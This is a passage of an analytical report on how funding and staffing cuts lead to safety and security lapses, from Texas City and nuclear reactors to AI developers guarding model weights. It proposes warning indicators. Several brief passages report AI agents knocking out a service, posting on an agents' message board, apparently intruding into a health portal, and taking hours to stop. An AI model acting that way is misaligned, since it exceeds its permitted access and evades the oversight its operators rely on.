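Both studies concern workplace injuries, which are often strains and falls. Injury rates are a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters, as Texas City showed, or of theft. Counts of official violations can also be misleading. Cohn and Wardlaw cite an earlier, smaller study in which companies with more debt had fewer safety violations, and suggest that companies can cut safety spending in ways that inspectors do not penalise.

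### Nuclear plants under new owners

In the late 1990s, many US states began opening electricity generation to competition. Utilities with state-regulated prices sold or transferred about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make money.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved at nuclear reactors that moved from regulated utilities to new owners. An earlier version in Hausman's doctoral thesis, *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013), gives detailed estimates for 103 reactors. It compares changes at the reactors that moved with changes over the same years at those that stayed with regulated utilities.

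| Measure | Overall change | Change at the same output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes | −17% | −28% |
| Fires | −46% | −54% |
| Serious enforcement actions by the regulator | −35% | −42% |
| Workers' average radiation dose | −18% | −69% |

The last column adjusts for reactors running more of the time under their new owners, which gave them more time in which problems could occur. In that column, only the falls in shutdowns and enforcement actions are statistically significant at the 5% level, and the radiation estimates are very imprecise.

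None of the overall falls passes that test, so the most cautious conclusion is that safety did not get worse. Hausman could rule out an overall rise of more than about 6% in shutdowns or enforcement actions. Fires were so rare that she could not rule out a rise of up to a quarter.

The evidence for a causal effect is fairly good because state electricity laws largely determined which reactors changed hands, and those reactors had safety records similar to the others' in the late 1990s. The main results also held when Hausman left out any single plant or year. However, some of the improvement may have come from utilities repairing weak plants to make them easier to sell.

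The likely explanation is that an idle reactor earns nothing. Nuclear plants are expensive to build but cheap to run, at about 2.2 cents per kilowatt-hour compared with 4.1 cents for plants that burn fossil fuels to make steam, so their owners make money almost every hour the plants run. A regulated utility could often charge its customers for replacement power during a shutdown, but the new owners could not. Hausman cites a newspaper report that one of them, Entergy, flew a specialist and his equipment between reactors on the company jet to repair a generator.

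The study is good evidence that pressure to make money need not weaken safety. It is weaker evidence about the effects of a shortage of money, since a working reactor brought in plenty to pay for repairs. The risk of a meltdown also could not be measured directly.

### When a safety failure costs revenue

Hausman's findings suggest a condition: cost pressure does less damage where a safety failure quickly costs the owner revenue.

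A crash is also bad for an airline's business, but crashes are so rare that managers could economise on maintenance for a long time without consequences. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, an airline with 75,000 flights a year would have had an accident about once every four years. The average reactor had an unplanned shutdown or power change almost every year, so its owner would find out much sooner that maintenance was slipping.

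High revenue can also discourage safety. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) found that injuries and safety violations at US metal mines rose substantially when metal prices rose. Higher prices meant that each hour spent on safety instead of digging lost the mine more revenue. When a mine's cash flow rose without this extra incentive to produce, injuries fell. Money for safety therefore helps most when stopping work to use it does not lose too much revenue.

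Hospitals are a rough test of the condition because they usually get paid for treating a patient even if the patient dies. Harvard Medical School's *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity* describes a study that compared 49 hospitals bought by private equity firms with 293 similar hospitals. At the acquired hospitals, emergency department deaths among patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, rose by seven per 10,000 visits, or 13%. But *Private Equity in the Hospital Industry*, which used private insurance claims, found no evidence of higher mortality at such hospitals, although they had cut jobs. The evidence on hospitals is too mixed to settle the question.

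Hausman names used-fuel storage and site security as aspects of nuclear safety that the new owners might neglect. A reactor can keep producing electricity with too few guards. The federal regulator can change the owner's incentives by shutting an unsafe plant, but only if its inspectors notice the problem.

### Mergers, layoffs and data breaches

There is much less research on security. According to IT Brew's *Binghamton team looks for correlation between layoffs and data loss* (2024), researchers at Binghamton University were only then preparing to test whether layoffs and data loss were connected. Good estimates of how layoffs affect breaches are still hard to find.

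The evidence is better for mergers, which can disrupt staff and systems in similar ways. *M&A Effect on Data Breaches in Hospitals* (Clement, 2023) used records from 2010 to 2022 for US hospitals, which must report breaches by law. It compared hospitals in the year before or after their merger closed to hospitals whose mergers were at least two years away. The probability of a breach was about 6% in the first group and 3% in the second.

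Hacking accounted for most of the difference, with a probability of 2.6% around a merger compared with 0.52%. Insider misconduct was about 30% more common than in the comparison group, where the figure was 2.7%, but the figures varied so much that chance could explain the increase.

Much of the extra hacking occurred before the merger closed, when the hospitals could not yet have combined their computer systems. Clement attributes this to news of the merger attracting attackers. The timing of the FTX theft suggests that a bankruptcy filing might do the same. But the hospitals' defences could also have weakened early, because staff may start leaving and managers may postpone upgrades once they hear about a merger.

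Breaches increased less when the hospital being bought was not in financial distress. This hints that distress makes a disruption more dangerous, but it does not isolate the effect of losing money or staff.

Comparing healthy companies with distressed ones would not isolate the effect of financial pressure on security. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, in *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?*, found that attacks were more likely at well-known companies and those with more intangible assets, a category that includes software and patents. A declining company may suffer fewer attacks because it has less worth stealing, even if its defences are worse. They also found that some attacks were followed by a decline in the victim's financial health, so a careless comparison could treat financial distress as the cause of a breach when it was the result.

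### How unreported breaches distort the figures

A breach enters the data only if someone detects and reports it. Suppose a company suffers 10 intrusions in a year and detects and reports 8. It then lays off half its security monitoring staff, and the next year it suffers 15 intrusions but detects and reports only 5. A study that relied on such records could conclude that layoffs reduce breaches.

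Rose recognised the same problem in reports of minor airline incidents. If struggling airlines reported a smaller share of their incidents, this could obscure a real link between low profits and danger, or even make it appear reversed. International flights had only 1% to 5% as many reported incidents as comparable domestic flights, probably in part because airlines could more easily leave international incidents unreported. Accident figures are more reliable because crashes are hard to hide.

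The bias can also be in the opposite direction. A buyer's inspection of a hospital's computers may uncover an old breach, which the hospital then reports around the time of the merger. Some of the increase that Clement found could therefore reflect better detection.

Even where the law requires hospitals to report breaches, they cannot report one they have not noticed. Clement found that ransomware attacks were significantly more common around mergers. These attacks are hard to miss because the attackers demand payment, whereas an employee who quietly copies files may go unnoticed. The lack of a significant increase in reported insider misconduct is therefore weak evidence that insiders behaved no worse.

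### Outages and silent copies at AI developers

When ChatGPT or Claude stops working, customers notice within minutes and some may switch to a rival, so even a developer that is short of money has a strong reason to keep the engineers who prevent outages. But if someone copies the model weights, the service keeps running and customers keep paying. The developer may lose sales later if a competitor uses the copy, but much of the harm could fall on people outside the company.

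If Hausman's condition holds for AI developers, those under financial pressure will tend to neglect access reviews and log reading before they neglect product reliability. Nobody has tested this on AI companies, but one episode at OpenAI is at least consistent with it. In July 2026, staff repaired the service that the company's agents had knocked out, but let the agents' evaluations resume.

Some routines should hold up better because they prevent both outages and theft. For example, a developer that checks every change to its settings is less likely to crash its service or expose its weights. Other security work interrupts the service, such as a patch that requires a restart. The mining results suggest that a boom could make this conflict worse, because each hour of delay would cost more.

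A leak of users' conversations is more visible than the copying of model weights, but it may still cost a developer little. Molitor's *Customer Responses and Economic Consequences of Data Breach Announcements* found that after a hospitality company disclosed a breach of more than 380 million customer records, its revenue fell for about two months and then recovered. People may react more strongly to a leak of their private conversations than to a leak of hotel bookings, but they may also find it harder to switch products if they rely on one at work.

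A company that is about to close can have less incentive to prevent outages. Hausman warned that a nuclear operator might skip safety repairs near the end of a plant's life, when it had no future profits to protect. An AI developer that hopes to sell its business still has a reason to keep the service running until the sale, but it has less reason to search for signs that someone has copied its models, because finding them could lower the sale price.

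## How cuts turn into lapses

Studies of many airlines or reactors can measure how often financial pressure coincides with accidents, but they show little of what happens inside an organisation between a cut and a failure, which individual cases show better. The eight cases below are not a representative sample, since most became famous because something went wrong.

| Case | Shock | Cuts | First routine to lapse | Time until failure was visible | Who already knew | What ended the decline |
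| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas City | Cost targets set by Amoco, then BP | Maintenance, training, a control-room operator | Equipment upkeep | About 13 years from the first cuts | Managers, auditors, operators | The explosion |
| Y-12 | Tight budgets, hands-off oversight | Patrols, federal checks | Camera repairs | About two years from the first warnings | Investigators, federal officials on site | The break-in |
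| Russian nuclear sites | Soviet collapse, inflation | Wages, heating, electricity | Patrols and alarms, though not at Luch | About five months at Luch | Guards and ministers; at Luch, only the thief | Regular pay, American equipment |
| FTX | Customers' withdrawals | None known | None, because the controls never existed | Under a day from the filing | Some executives and employees | Staff moved the remaining coins |
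| Twitter | Takeover and layoffs | Half the staff | Security review before launches | Days | Security and privacy chiefs | Unclear; an assessor found a working programme from May 2023 |
| xAI, 2025 | None; fast growth | None known | Disabling a leaked key | 59 days | The employee who posted the key | A second warning from outside |
| OpenAI, 2026 | None clear; fast growth | Some insider-risk staff in 2025 | Passing on warnings | About eight weeks | One team, on-call staff | Too early to tell |
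| Character.AI | Cash shortage, bankruptcy | Computing, staff | None known | No reported failure | No reported failure | Sale pending |

### Patterns and exceptions

In most of these cases, somebody inside knew about the problem. Auditors had described the poor state of Texas City's equipment, and a team at OpenAI had seen the agents' message board. At FTX, executives joked about losing track of millions of dollars and the company cracked down on people who raised problems, according to Fortune's (2023) account of the new managers' report. The pattern may partly reflect hindsight, but it suggests that lack of information was seldom the main difficulty. The people who knew usually could not order a repair, hire anyone or stop the work.

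How soon a failure became visible had little to do with the size of the cut and more to do with who could see the failure. After the takeover, Twitter had "alarming site outages", according to a government filing quoted in WebJosh's *US says Elon Musk should not be immune to testifying*, and users noticed those immediately. Users could not see that half the security controls had no owner. The same filing made that public ten months after the layoffs. Texas City's operators had worked around faulty instruments for years before a unit startup that depended on several of those instruments at once.

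The first routines to lapse were mostly ones whose absence no customer would notice, such as repairing a camera or checking that someone had disabled a key. Most of the declines ended because of an accident or an outsider, though a sample like this would rarely include organisations that reversed their own decline.

A shock was neither necessary nor sufficient for a lapse. OpenAI and xAI had lapses while they were growing, and FTX neglected its security when it had plenty of money. Conversely, the reactors Hausman studied became no less safe under owners with a stronger incentive to make money, and nobody has reported a breach at Character.AI.

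### The capability trap, step by step

Texas City's equipment was in poor condition even though the refinery spent more on maintenance than similar ones. In 1991, the chemical company DuPont also found that it spent 10% to 30% more on maintenance per dollar of plant than the best companies in its industry, yet its plants ran 10% to 15% less of the time.

In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) draw on more than a dozen company case studies to explain how an organisation gets into this position. In their model, output depends on hours worked and on capability, meaning how much each hour achieves. A 20% longer working week can raise output by 20%, but only while the overtime lasts. Time spent on maintenance, training or better methods raises the output of every later hour. Without that time, capability declines as machines age and procedures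 go out of date.

The trap then works as follows:

1. Output falls short of its target, perhaps because managers have cut staff or raised the target. They press people to work harder.
2. People take fewer breaks and work longer, which closes part of the gap.
3. When they have no more hours to give, they take time from maintenance, training and record-keeping.
4. Output rises. Machines that would have stopped for maintenance keep running, and the neglect has not yet done any damage.
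5. Months or years later, breakdowns increase. Staff have to deal with these immediately, so they have even less time for maintenance.
6. Output falls further below the target than before, and managers press harder.

Results improve before they worsen because the extra hours raise output immediately, while capability takes time to decay. When managers try to escape the trap, results worsen before they improve, because taking working machines out of service for maintenance lowers output and raises costs. Repenning and Sterman estimate that improvement takes a few months for fairly simple processes, such as running machines in a workshop, and several years or more for very complex ones, such as product development.

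Managers also tend to draw the wrong lesson from the good months. Suppose they need six more hours of work a week from each person. Staff find two hours by cutting breaks and take the other four from maintenance and training. Managers see the extra output but not the skipped maintenance and training, so they conclude that people had been slacking and that pressure works. They overestimate its effect threefold, because only two of the six hours were added work. Staff have reasons not to correct them. At one company the engineers called their weekly progress review the "liars' club", because everyone hid known defects in the hope that someone else's would come to light first. Companies also tend to promote the people who rescue late projects, who then favour others like themselves.

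This account fits Texas City well, and a later conference paper, *The Capability Trap*, applies it to the fatal collapse of a road bridge in Minnesota. The account fits some security work less well. A factory that skips maintenance eventually produces less, so its managers learn that something is wrong. A developer that skips access reviews may get no such signal, so the apparent improvement can last until a theft or even after one.

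### A refinery that improved while facing closure

BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, is an exception to the usual decline. Cost-cutting in the 1980s had pushed it into the trap, and by the early 1990s it was well behind other American refineries. In 1994 three employees introduced a training game, developed at DuPont, in which players ran a simulated plant and saw the delayed effects of their maintenance decisions. Eventually 80% of the staff took part. Maintenance costs rose 30% in the first six months, an increase managers had learned to expect from playing the game.

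BP put the refinery up for sale in January 1996 and made further cuts. A few months later it announced that it would close the site, and some experienced people left. Yet the average time between pump failures rose from 12 months to 58, and safety incidents fell by three-quarters. In 1998 another company agreed to buy the refinery for $215 million.

One refinery team stopped the plant from burning off surplus butane. The job took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year. Members of the team had known how to do it for eight years but had believed there was no time or money for improvements. After a cut, people may likewise overestimate how short they are of time and money.

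Lima's figures come largely from presentations by people involved in the programme, and Repenning and Sterman give no comparison refinery. DuPont's results are more convincing because direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that adopted the programme, while they rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not. However, the plants that adopted it may also have had keener managers, which could explain some of the difference. Later company-wide job cuts limited how far DuPont could expand the programme.

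### An invented example with 400 controls

The effects of a small cut can add up quickly. Before any cut, a hypothetical developer has 400 security controls, of which 8 are faulty, and another 40 develop faults each month. Five people can each repair 10 a month, or 50 in total, so the backlog stays low.

Managers then move two of the five to product work. The remaining three repair 30 controls a month, so the backlog grows by 10.

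| Time since the move | Faulty controls | Share of all controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 8 | 2% |
| 1 month | 18 | 4.5% |
| 3 months | 38 | 9.5% |
| 6 months | 68 | 17% |
| 12 months | 128 | 32% |

After one month, the product team has two more people and more than 95% of the controls still work, so a manager could reasonably think the security team had been too large. After a year, about a third of the controls are faulty. Moving both people back would reduce the backlog by only 10 controls a month, so recovery would take another year. The developer would need eight people to clear it in three months.

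Now suppose an intruder has to get past three controls whose faults are independent. At the start, the chance that all three are faulty is 2% × 2% × 2%, or 1 in 125,000. After a year it is 32% × 32% × 32%, or about 1 in 31. Each control has become 16 times as likely to be faulty, so the chance that all three are faulty has grown by a factor of 16 × 16 × 16, or 4,096.

The example is too pessimistic in one way, because a control that is already faulty can't break again. If about 10% of the working controls break each month, the backlog reaches about 79 after a year and levels off at 106. The chance that all three controls are faulty still rises nearly a thousandfold.

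It is also too optimistic because it leaves out the capability trap. Faulty controls cause incidents, which the same three people have to handle. If incidents take up the time they need for five repairs a month, the backlog grows by 15 a month instead of 10.

### Why controls fail together

The figure of 4,096 is correct only if the three controls fail independently, and a budget cut tends to make them less independent. One overworked person may look after all three, or all three may depend on the same login system. In the extreme case they always fail together, and an intruder who finds one faulty control can get past all of them.

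| Relationship between the three controls | Chance all are faulty at the start | Chance after a year | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 1 in 125,000 | About 1 in 31 | 4,096 times |
| Always fail together | 1 in 50 | About 1 in 3 | 16 times |

A shared cause of failure makes the increase in risk look much smaller, but the company is in more danger both before and after the cut. Before the cut, it may believe that three layers reduce the risk to 1 in 125,000 when the true figure is 1 in 50. Most real companies would fall between the two rows.

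In the investigated cases, several safeguards failed from shared causes. At Texas City, one neglected maintenance programme was responsible for a misleading level gauge, a jammed alarm and an unreadable sight glass, all of which monitored the liquid in the same tower. At Y-12, the fixed camera and the other device that could have revealed the intruders were in the same repair backlog. The guards who were supposed to make up for broken equipment had also grown used to false alarms from the same system.

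Intruders weaken the assumption further because they choose where to attack. The calculation applies to three controls picked at random, but an intruder who can test many ways into a network needs only one where all the controls are faulty. A departing engineer may already know where to look for one.

### Four routes from a cut to a failure

The capability trap explains the loss of upkeep, and the Texas City refinery is the clearest case of that loss. The refinery still had its instruments and most of its operators, but the equipment gradually stopped working as designed. This kind of decline is usually slow, and money can reverse it if managers spend it on maintenance instead of the latest breakdown.

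A company can lose knowledge in an afternoon. Twitter's software mostly kept running after the layoffs, but many of the people who could have explained the controls that no longer had an owner were gone. Nearly every employee the FTC had identified as a main contact for privacy or data security left or lost their job before the agency could interview them, according to the filing quoted in Fortune (2023). A company can hire replacements, but they need time to find out what their predecessors did. In October 2023 X Corp. said an outside assessor's report had "vindicated" it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Says Outside Report Shows It Followed FTC Privacy Order* (2023). If X was right, it had rebuilt enough of its programme within a year to satisfy the assessor.

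Employees whose loyalty has weakened can get around controls that work as well as before. At Luch, the plant's accounting was no worse in 1992 than in earlier years, but the value of Leonid Smirnov's pay had fallen. Better upkeep of the accounting system would not have caught him, because he stayed within the losses it allowed. Insiders may also have motives other than hardship. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee over a recording device hidden in an executive conference room, BetaKit reported. OpenAI was growing at the time, and the case is still only an allegation.

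The federal officials overseeing Y-12 thought they could not insist on repairs, and without that challenge a broken camera could go unrepaired for six months. OpenAI's disputed reorganisation of its Preparedness team could similarly weaken oversight if the people assessing catastrophic risks now find it harder to object to a launch, though they may have as much influence as before. The reorganisation came after Sam Altman had asked staff to cut back on "side quests", according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*.

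A single cut can cause lapses in several of these ways. If an AI developer lays off an engineer who patches servers, it loses some of its capacity for maintenance and any knowledge the engineer had not written down. Colleagues who expect to be laid off next may care less about protecting the company. If the engineer also reviewed other people's requests for access, the company loses someone who could question those requests.

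### Would a funding crash make AI development safer?

People who worry about the dangers of AI disagree about whether a collapse in funding would be good news.

Less money would probably mean fewer and slower launches. Todd, a writer, has warned that AI shares could crash. A reader replied that AI progress depends on rapid growth in investment and in the number of people joining the field. A crash would interrupt both, so it might slow AI more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet. Slower launches would give staff the time that David Robinson said they lacked at OpenAI. They would also help outside evaluators. According to Babel's Ukrainian summary of *Financial Times* reporting, several employees of the UK AI Security Institute took sick leave because of stress, and four people blamed the strain on tight deadlines for testing models.

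The boom is also a poor baseline for judging how a crash affects safety. Industry insiders told Mills (2026), in *With $7 trillion on the line*, that the race for supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety. OpenAI's researchers took on a famous mathematical problem after seeing rumours online that Anthropic had already solved it, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX AI supported slowing down but had no plan for doing it or for checking that everyone complied, whereas a crash might slow them all without an agreement.

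*We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, an essay written when OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $300 billion, treats a crash as a chance to pass lasting rules. It predicts that executives short of money would struggle to resist new restrictions while journalists and the public turned against them. But it also expects people to ridicule warnings about powerful AI once the industry has disappointed its investors. Legislators might then restrict the use of personal data or protect workers' jobs but do nothing about the security of model weights.

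AI companies can also lose political strength without a market crash. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from investors and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. It reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, while groups campaigning for AI safety had become major funders (Hashim and Irwin 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). That quarter ended five weeks before share prices fell sharply on 5 November.

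The counterargument is that a crash would not make existing models less dangerous, and their developers would have to protect them with less money and perhaps fewer people. Readers who replied to the essay, however, pointed out that companies can quickly reduce spending on training and research, and that an oversupply of data centres would make computing cheap. This could leave enough money for a security team, which costs far less than a large training run. But managers would still have to choose to keep the team, and Texas City's budget shrank in a year when the refinery made more than $1 billion. Cheap computing would also help anyone who had stolen a model and wanted to run it.

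A severe crash could scatter models and staff among many companies, as is happening on a small scale at Character.AI. Disney's licence would be perpetual under the proposed sales there, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). If a frontier developer broke up this way, several organisations might have to protect copies of its weights, and former employees would take its training secrets to new jobs. Some of the essay's readers expected a gentler outcome, in which a rich backer would rescue or buy a failing company, as Microsoft might do with OpenAI. A large buyer might protect the weights better than the seller had, but only if the handover went well.

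A crash might also slow some developers more than others. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) warns that a crash could speed up China's rise in AI. American companies that feared losing their lead would then have a reason to keep launching products while they cut costs. The crash could also reduce outside scrutiny, because some donors to AI safety groups hold much of their wealth in AI companies.

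A funding crash would probably do security discipline more harm than good at first. Layoffs can remove the people responsible for security controls within days, as they did at Twitter, whereas slower launches would take months to give the remaining staff more time. The effect over several years is much less certain, because a long slowdown could keep developers from building more dangerous models before they had learned to protect them. After a moderate fall in funding, companies could cancel some training runs and keep their security staff, or they could keep racing and cut the people who bring in no revenue, but a company that has run out of cash may not have that choice.

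## Warning signs of declining discipline

Customers seldom notice the first lapses after a funding or staffing cut, so a company will usually find them early only if someone counts them. At its Texas City refinery, BP relied on the injury rate, a lagging indicator that improved while the equipment decayed. A leading indicator, such as the number of overdue repairs, worsens before an accident or breach.

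### The oil industry's four tiers

In 2007 the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), an oil and gas trade association, and the steelworkers' union to develop standard measures of process safety. The CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) explains that BP had sometimes collected information that could have warned it, but had not used that information systematically. API published Recommended Practice 754 in 2010. The fourth edition, published in August 2026, keeps the original four tiers but adjusts some cost limits for inflation (API, 2026).

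| Tier | What it counts | Example | Main audience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Releases of material with serious consequences | A leak kills a worker or forces an evacuation | Public |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A leak injures a worker, who misses no work | Public |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems that stop short of such harm | A tower fills above its safe limit, but operators drain it in time | Internal |
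| 4 | How well staff carry out safety routines | An alarm inspection is overdue | Internal |

By these definitions, the earlier overfilling of the tower at Texas City was a Tier 3 warning, and the unfinished process safety tasks were a Tier 4 warning.

Tiers 1 and 2 have standard definitions so that companies can compare themselves. API calculates the rate by multiplying the number of events by 200,000, roughly the hours 100 people work in a year, and dividing by the total hours worked. A refinery with three events in 2 million hours has a rate of 0.3. Companies define their own Tier 3 and Tier 4 measures because their equipment differs. API (2012) testified to the CSB that each site must report all four tiers to its employees every year but need only give the local community a summary of the first two. Tiers 3 and 4, which give the earliest warnings, therefore mostly stay inside the company.

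AIChE's *Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators* explains that the scheme assumes minor events become more frequent before a major one. This works only if the minor and major events share causes. Counting falls did not help BP predict an explosion because falls and explosions have different causes. API's testimony quoted the safety researcher Andrew Hopkins, who argued that an indicator should measure whether controls work, and that it matters little whether people call it leading or lagging.

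API's *Recommended Practice 754* page suggests that the scheme may suit other industries where a loss of containment can cause harm. A theft of model weights resembles a chemical leak in that respect, but it can go unnoticed. A developer cannot count a Tier 1 event it does not know about, so it needs the lower tiers even more than a refinery does.

### Seven signs for an AI developer

The Tier 4 examples in API (2024) include unfinished safety actions, overdue training, emergency drills and faults in critical equipment. The table adapts the idea to the controls that protect model weights and users' data. It also uses a staffing baseline, a documented minimum of posts and skills needed to operate safely. These signs are plausible given the cases described earlier, but how well they predict breaches is unknown.

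| Sign | How to count it | Bad trend | How to game it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controls without owners | Share of controls for which no current employee has confirmed responsibility this quarter | Rises after departures and stays high | Put one manager's name on all of them |
| Age of unfixed faults | Number of known faults more than 30 days old | Grows although staff close as many faults as before | Close an old fault and reopen it as a new one |
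| Time to remove leavers' access | Hours from departure until staff have closed every account and changed every shared key | The slowest cases get slower during layoffs | Count only the email account |
| Alarms left unreviewed | Share of alarms nobody has examined within a day | Rises, or staff spend only seconds on each alarm | Dismiss alarms in bulk or make the system less sensitive |
| Expired exceptions | Temporary permissions to break a rule that are still in use after their end date | The same ones appear every quarter | Keep extending the end date |
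| Postponed drills | Share of scheduled drills that staff held late or not at all | The same drill slips twice | Record a short discussion as a drill |
| Vacant security posts | Share of baseline posts that are empty, and for how long | Posts needed for night cover stay empty | Abolish the posts |

A poorly chosen statistic can hide a decline even if nobody is manipulating the figures. If a team has ten unfixed faults that are each 100 days old, and 30 more appear that are five days old, the average age drops from 100 days to about 29, although the team now has four times as many faults. Counting the faults older than 30 days avoids this problem. Average repair time can also mislead because it usually covers only finished repairs, so a team that fixes the easy faults in a day and ignores the hard ones will look fast.

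Averages are also misleading as a measure of how long leavers keep their access. If 95 of 100 leavers lose access within an hour and five keep it for a month, the typical leaver's access lasts an hour, but the main concern is the other five. The count should include contractors and people who have changed jobs within the company. Jasmine Wang, who said OpenAI had left her with access she no longer needed to an executive's mailbox, would not have appeared in a count of leavers until her dismissal.

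Some of the tricks are easy to detect with a second measure. At Twitter, about half the security controls had lost their owners. Naming one person as the owner of all those controls would have cut that share to zero without restoring any reviews, but counting the controls per owner would have revealed this. Similarly, counting renewals would show which exceptions have become normal practice, such as a temporary permission that managers have extended six times.

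Vacancies need to be measured against the number of posts that existed before the cuts. Suppose a security team has 20 posts with five empty, a vacancy rate of 25%. If managers abolish four of the empty posts, the rate falls to about 6%, even though the same 15 people are doing the work.

Alarm reviews and drills are harder to measure because staff can complete them without doing them well. Guards who face hundreds of false alarms a day, as at Y-12, may review every alarm and still miss a real one. Supervisors can check for this by setting off a test alarm and watching how staff respond. A drill should likewise test the whole response, which a tabletop discussion cannot do.

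Paying people to improve these figures encourages gaming, but leaving the figures out of bonuses can encourage neglect, as it seems to have done at Texas City. Reading several signs together is safer, partly because improving one dishonestly may not improve the others. For example, abolishing night posts lowers the vacancy rate, but alarms still pile up overnight. A single figure can also jump by chance. If a company holds four drills a year and postpones one because of illness, its postponement rate is 25%.

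A developer could also count Tier 3 events, such as an attempt to copy weights that got past one control before another stopped it. These events are closer to harm than an overdue drill is, but the count depends on staff noticing them.

### What outsiders can see

All seven signs depend on internal records. Outsiders may learn one of the figures from a court case, a whistleblower or an incident report, as they did at Twitter, but usually they have to rely on less direct evidence.

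Departures are the most visible sign but, as the cases of OpenAI and Anthropic showed, a poor one. Job advertisements are also ambiguous. Ten new advertisements for security engineers could mean ten people have resigned or the team is growing. If the advertisements disappear, the company may have filled the posts or frozen hiring. An advertisement that stays up for eight months is somewhat more informative, since the company evidently wants to fill the post and has not.

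A safety report that is published weeks after the model it describes suggests that staff were short of time or that managers did not wait for them. But the company may have finished the tests before the launch and delayed only the writing. Unpaid bills are stronger evidence of a shortage of money. They can also weaken security directly if a supplier stops providing a monitoring service, much as power companies cut off the alarms at some Russian nuclear sites. Outsiders often hear about unpaid bills only when a supplier sues.

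Anyone can check for changes to published commitments by comparing two versions of a document. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the research organisation SaferAI, between February and August 2025 xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Google DeepMind had promised to update its safety arguments as it learned more, but in a later version wrote only that it "may" do so. Neither company gave a clear reason, whereas Anthropic published a long explanation when it removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally.

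The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped such pledges. It noted that, for the first time, xAI had not answered its survey. These changes make the companies less accountable, but they do not show that staff have abandoned any practices, since a company can weaken a public promise while improving its internal routines. xAI was also raising billions of dollars when it weakened its framework, so a weaker promise does not necessarily mean that a company is short of money.

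### Meta and the Virtue AI team

In June 2026 Meta hired the founders and staff of Virtue AI, a startup that tested AI systems for weaknesses and made software to restrict what those systems did in use. Virtue AI had worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government's standards institute. People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team* reports that an internal memo announcing the hires called keeping AI systems safe "foundational".

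Four months later Meta let the team go. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) quoted Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, as saying, "Unfortunately, the arrangement didn't work out as planned." Stone blamed clashing work styles and said that Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division the team had joined, remained focused on AI safety, alignment and frontier risk.

The departures could suggest that Meta was losing interest in safety, or that the team had asked for changes managers did not want. The hires could also have failed for ordinary reasons. Meta had managed without these people until June, so in October it may have been in the same position as before they joined. It would be worse off if it had given them responsibility for controls that other staff used to handle, or had cancelled other hiring because they were coming. The team specialised in the behaviour and misuse of AI systems,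 so losing it may have had little effect on the protection of Meta's weights.

Meta could settle much of this by publishing figures for three of the seven signs: whether any controls lost their owners, how quickly it removed the team's access and whether it is filling the posts. It has not done so. Independent ratings do not help either. The Future of Life Institute raised Meta from sixth place to fourth in July, but it stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the team's arrival was reported. Former employees might know more, but the institute also criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, so their silence would not be very reassuring.

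### Why a quiet period proves little

Fewer reported incidents can mean that fewer people are looking for them, as with the unreported breaches described earlier. If a developer loses log reviewers over a year, and attackers and careless employees take advantage of the gaps, reports may fall even as incidents increase.

| Quarter | Actual incidents | Share detected | Detected | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
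| 1 | 20 | 80% | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | 25 | 60% | 15 | 10 |
| 3 | 30 | 40% | 12 | 18 |
| 4 | 40 | 25% | 10 | 30 |

Managers see only the detected incidents, which have fallen by more than a third while actual incidents have doubled.

The developer can estimate how many incidents it is missing by staging harmless ones without telling the people on duty. If testers stage 20 in the last quarter and staff catch five, the detection rate is about 25%, and the ten real incidents detected suggest a true total of about 40. With only 20 tests, the detection rate could plausibly be from 9% to 49%, which would put the true total between about 20 and 115. The estimate also assumes that staged incidents are as hard to spot as real ones, but a skilled thief may be much harder to catch. Still, a fall from 16 catches to five over a year would be a clear warning, whatever the true total.

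People may also see a problem and not report it. After layoffs, an engineer may be reluctant to admit posting a key publicly, and a manager may not want to draw attention to a team already targeted for cuts.

An increase in reported incidents is not necessarily a bad sign, because the company may be looking more carefully. OpenAI found the intrusion into an Australian health portal by reviewing past activity, and a company that did no such review would have had fewer incidents on record. Figures from a new reporting system are especially hard to interpret. When refineries began collecting Tier 1 data in 2010, the American Petroleum Institute did not expect to publish results by named company until it had the 2014 data, because staff first had to learn the definitions and apply them consistently.

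### What developers disclose

Leading AI developers do not appear to publish regular figures for any of the seven signs. The Future of Life Institute said it could not assess how much companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. Only five of the nine companies it graded answered its survey, and it had no way to verify their answers.

Some relevant numbers become public after an incident, such as the 90 minutes Anthropic took to cut off a leaked key and the two hours or more OpenAI took to stop an agent in September. These numbers are useful, but they describe single incidents that were important enough to explain, so they do not show whether responses had been getting slower.

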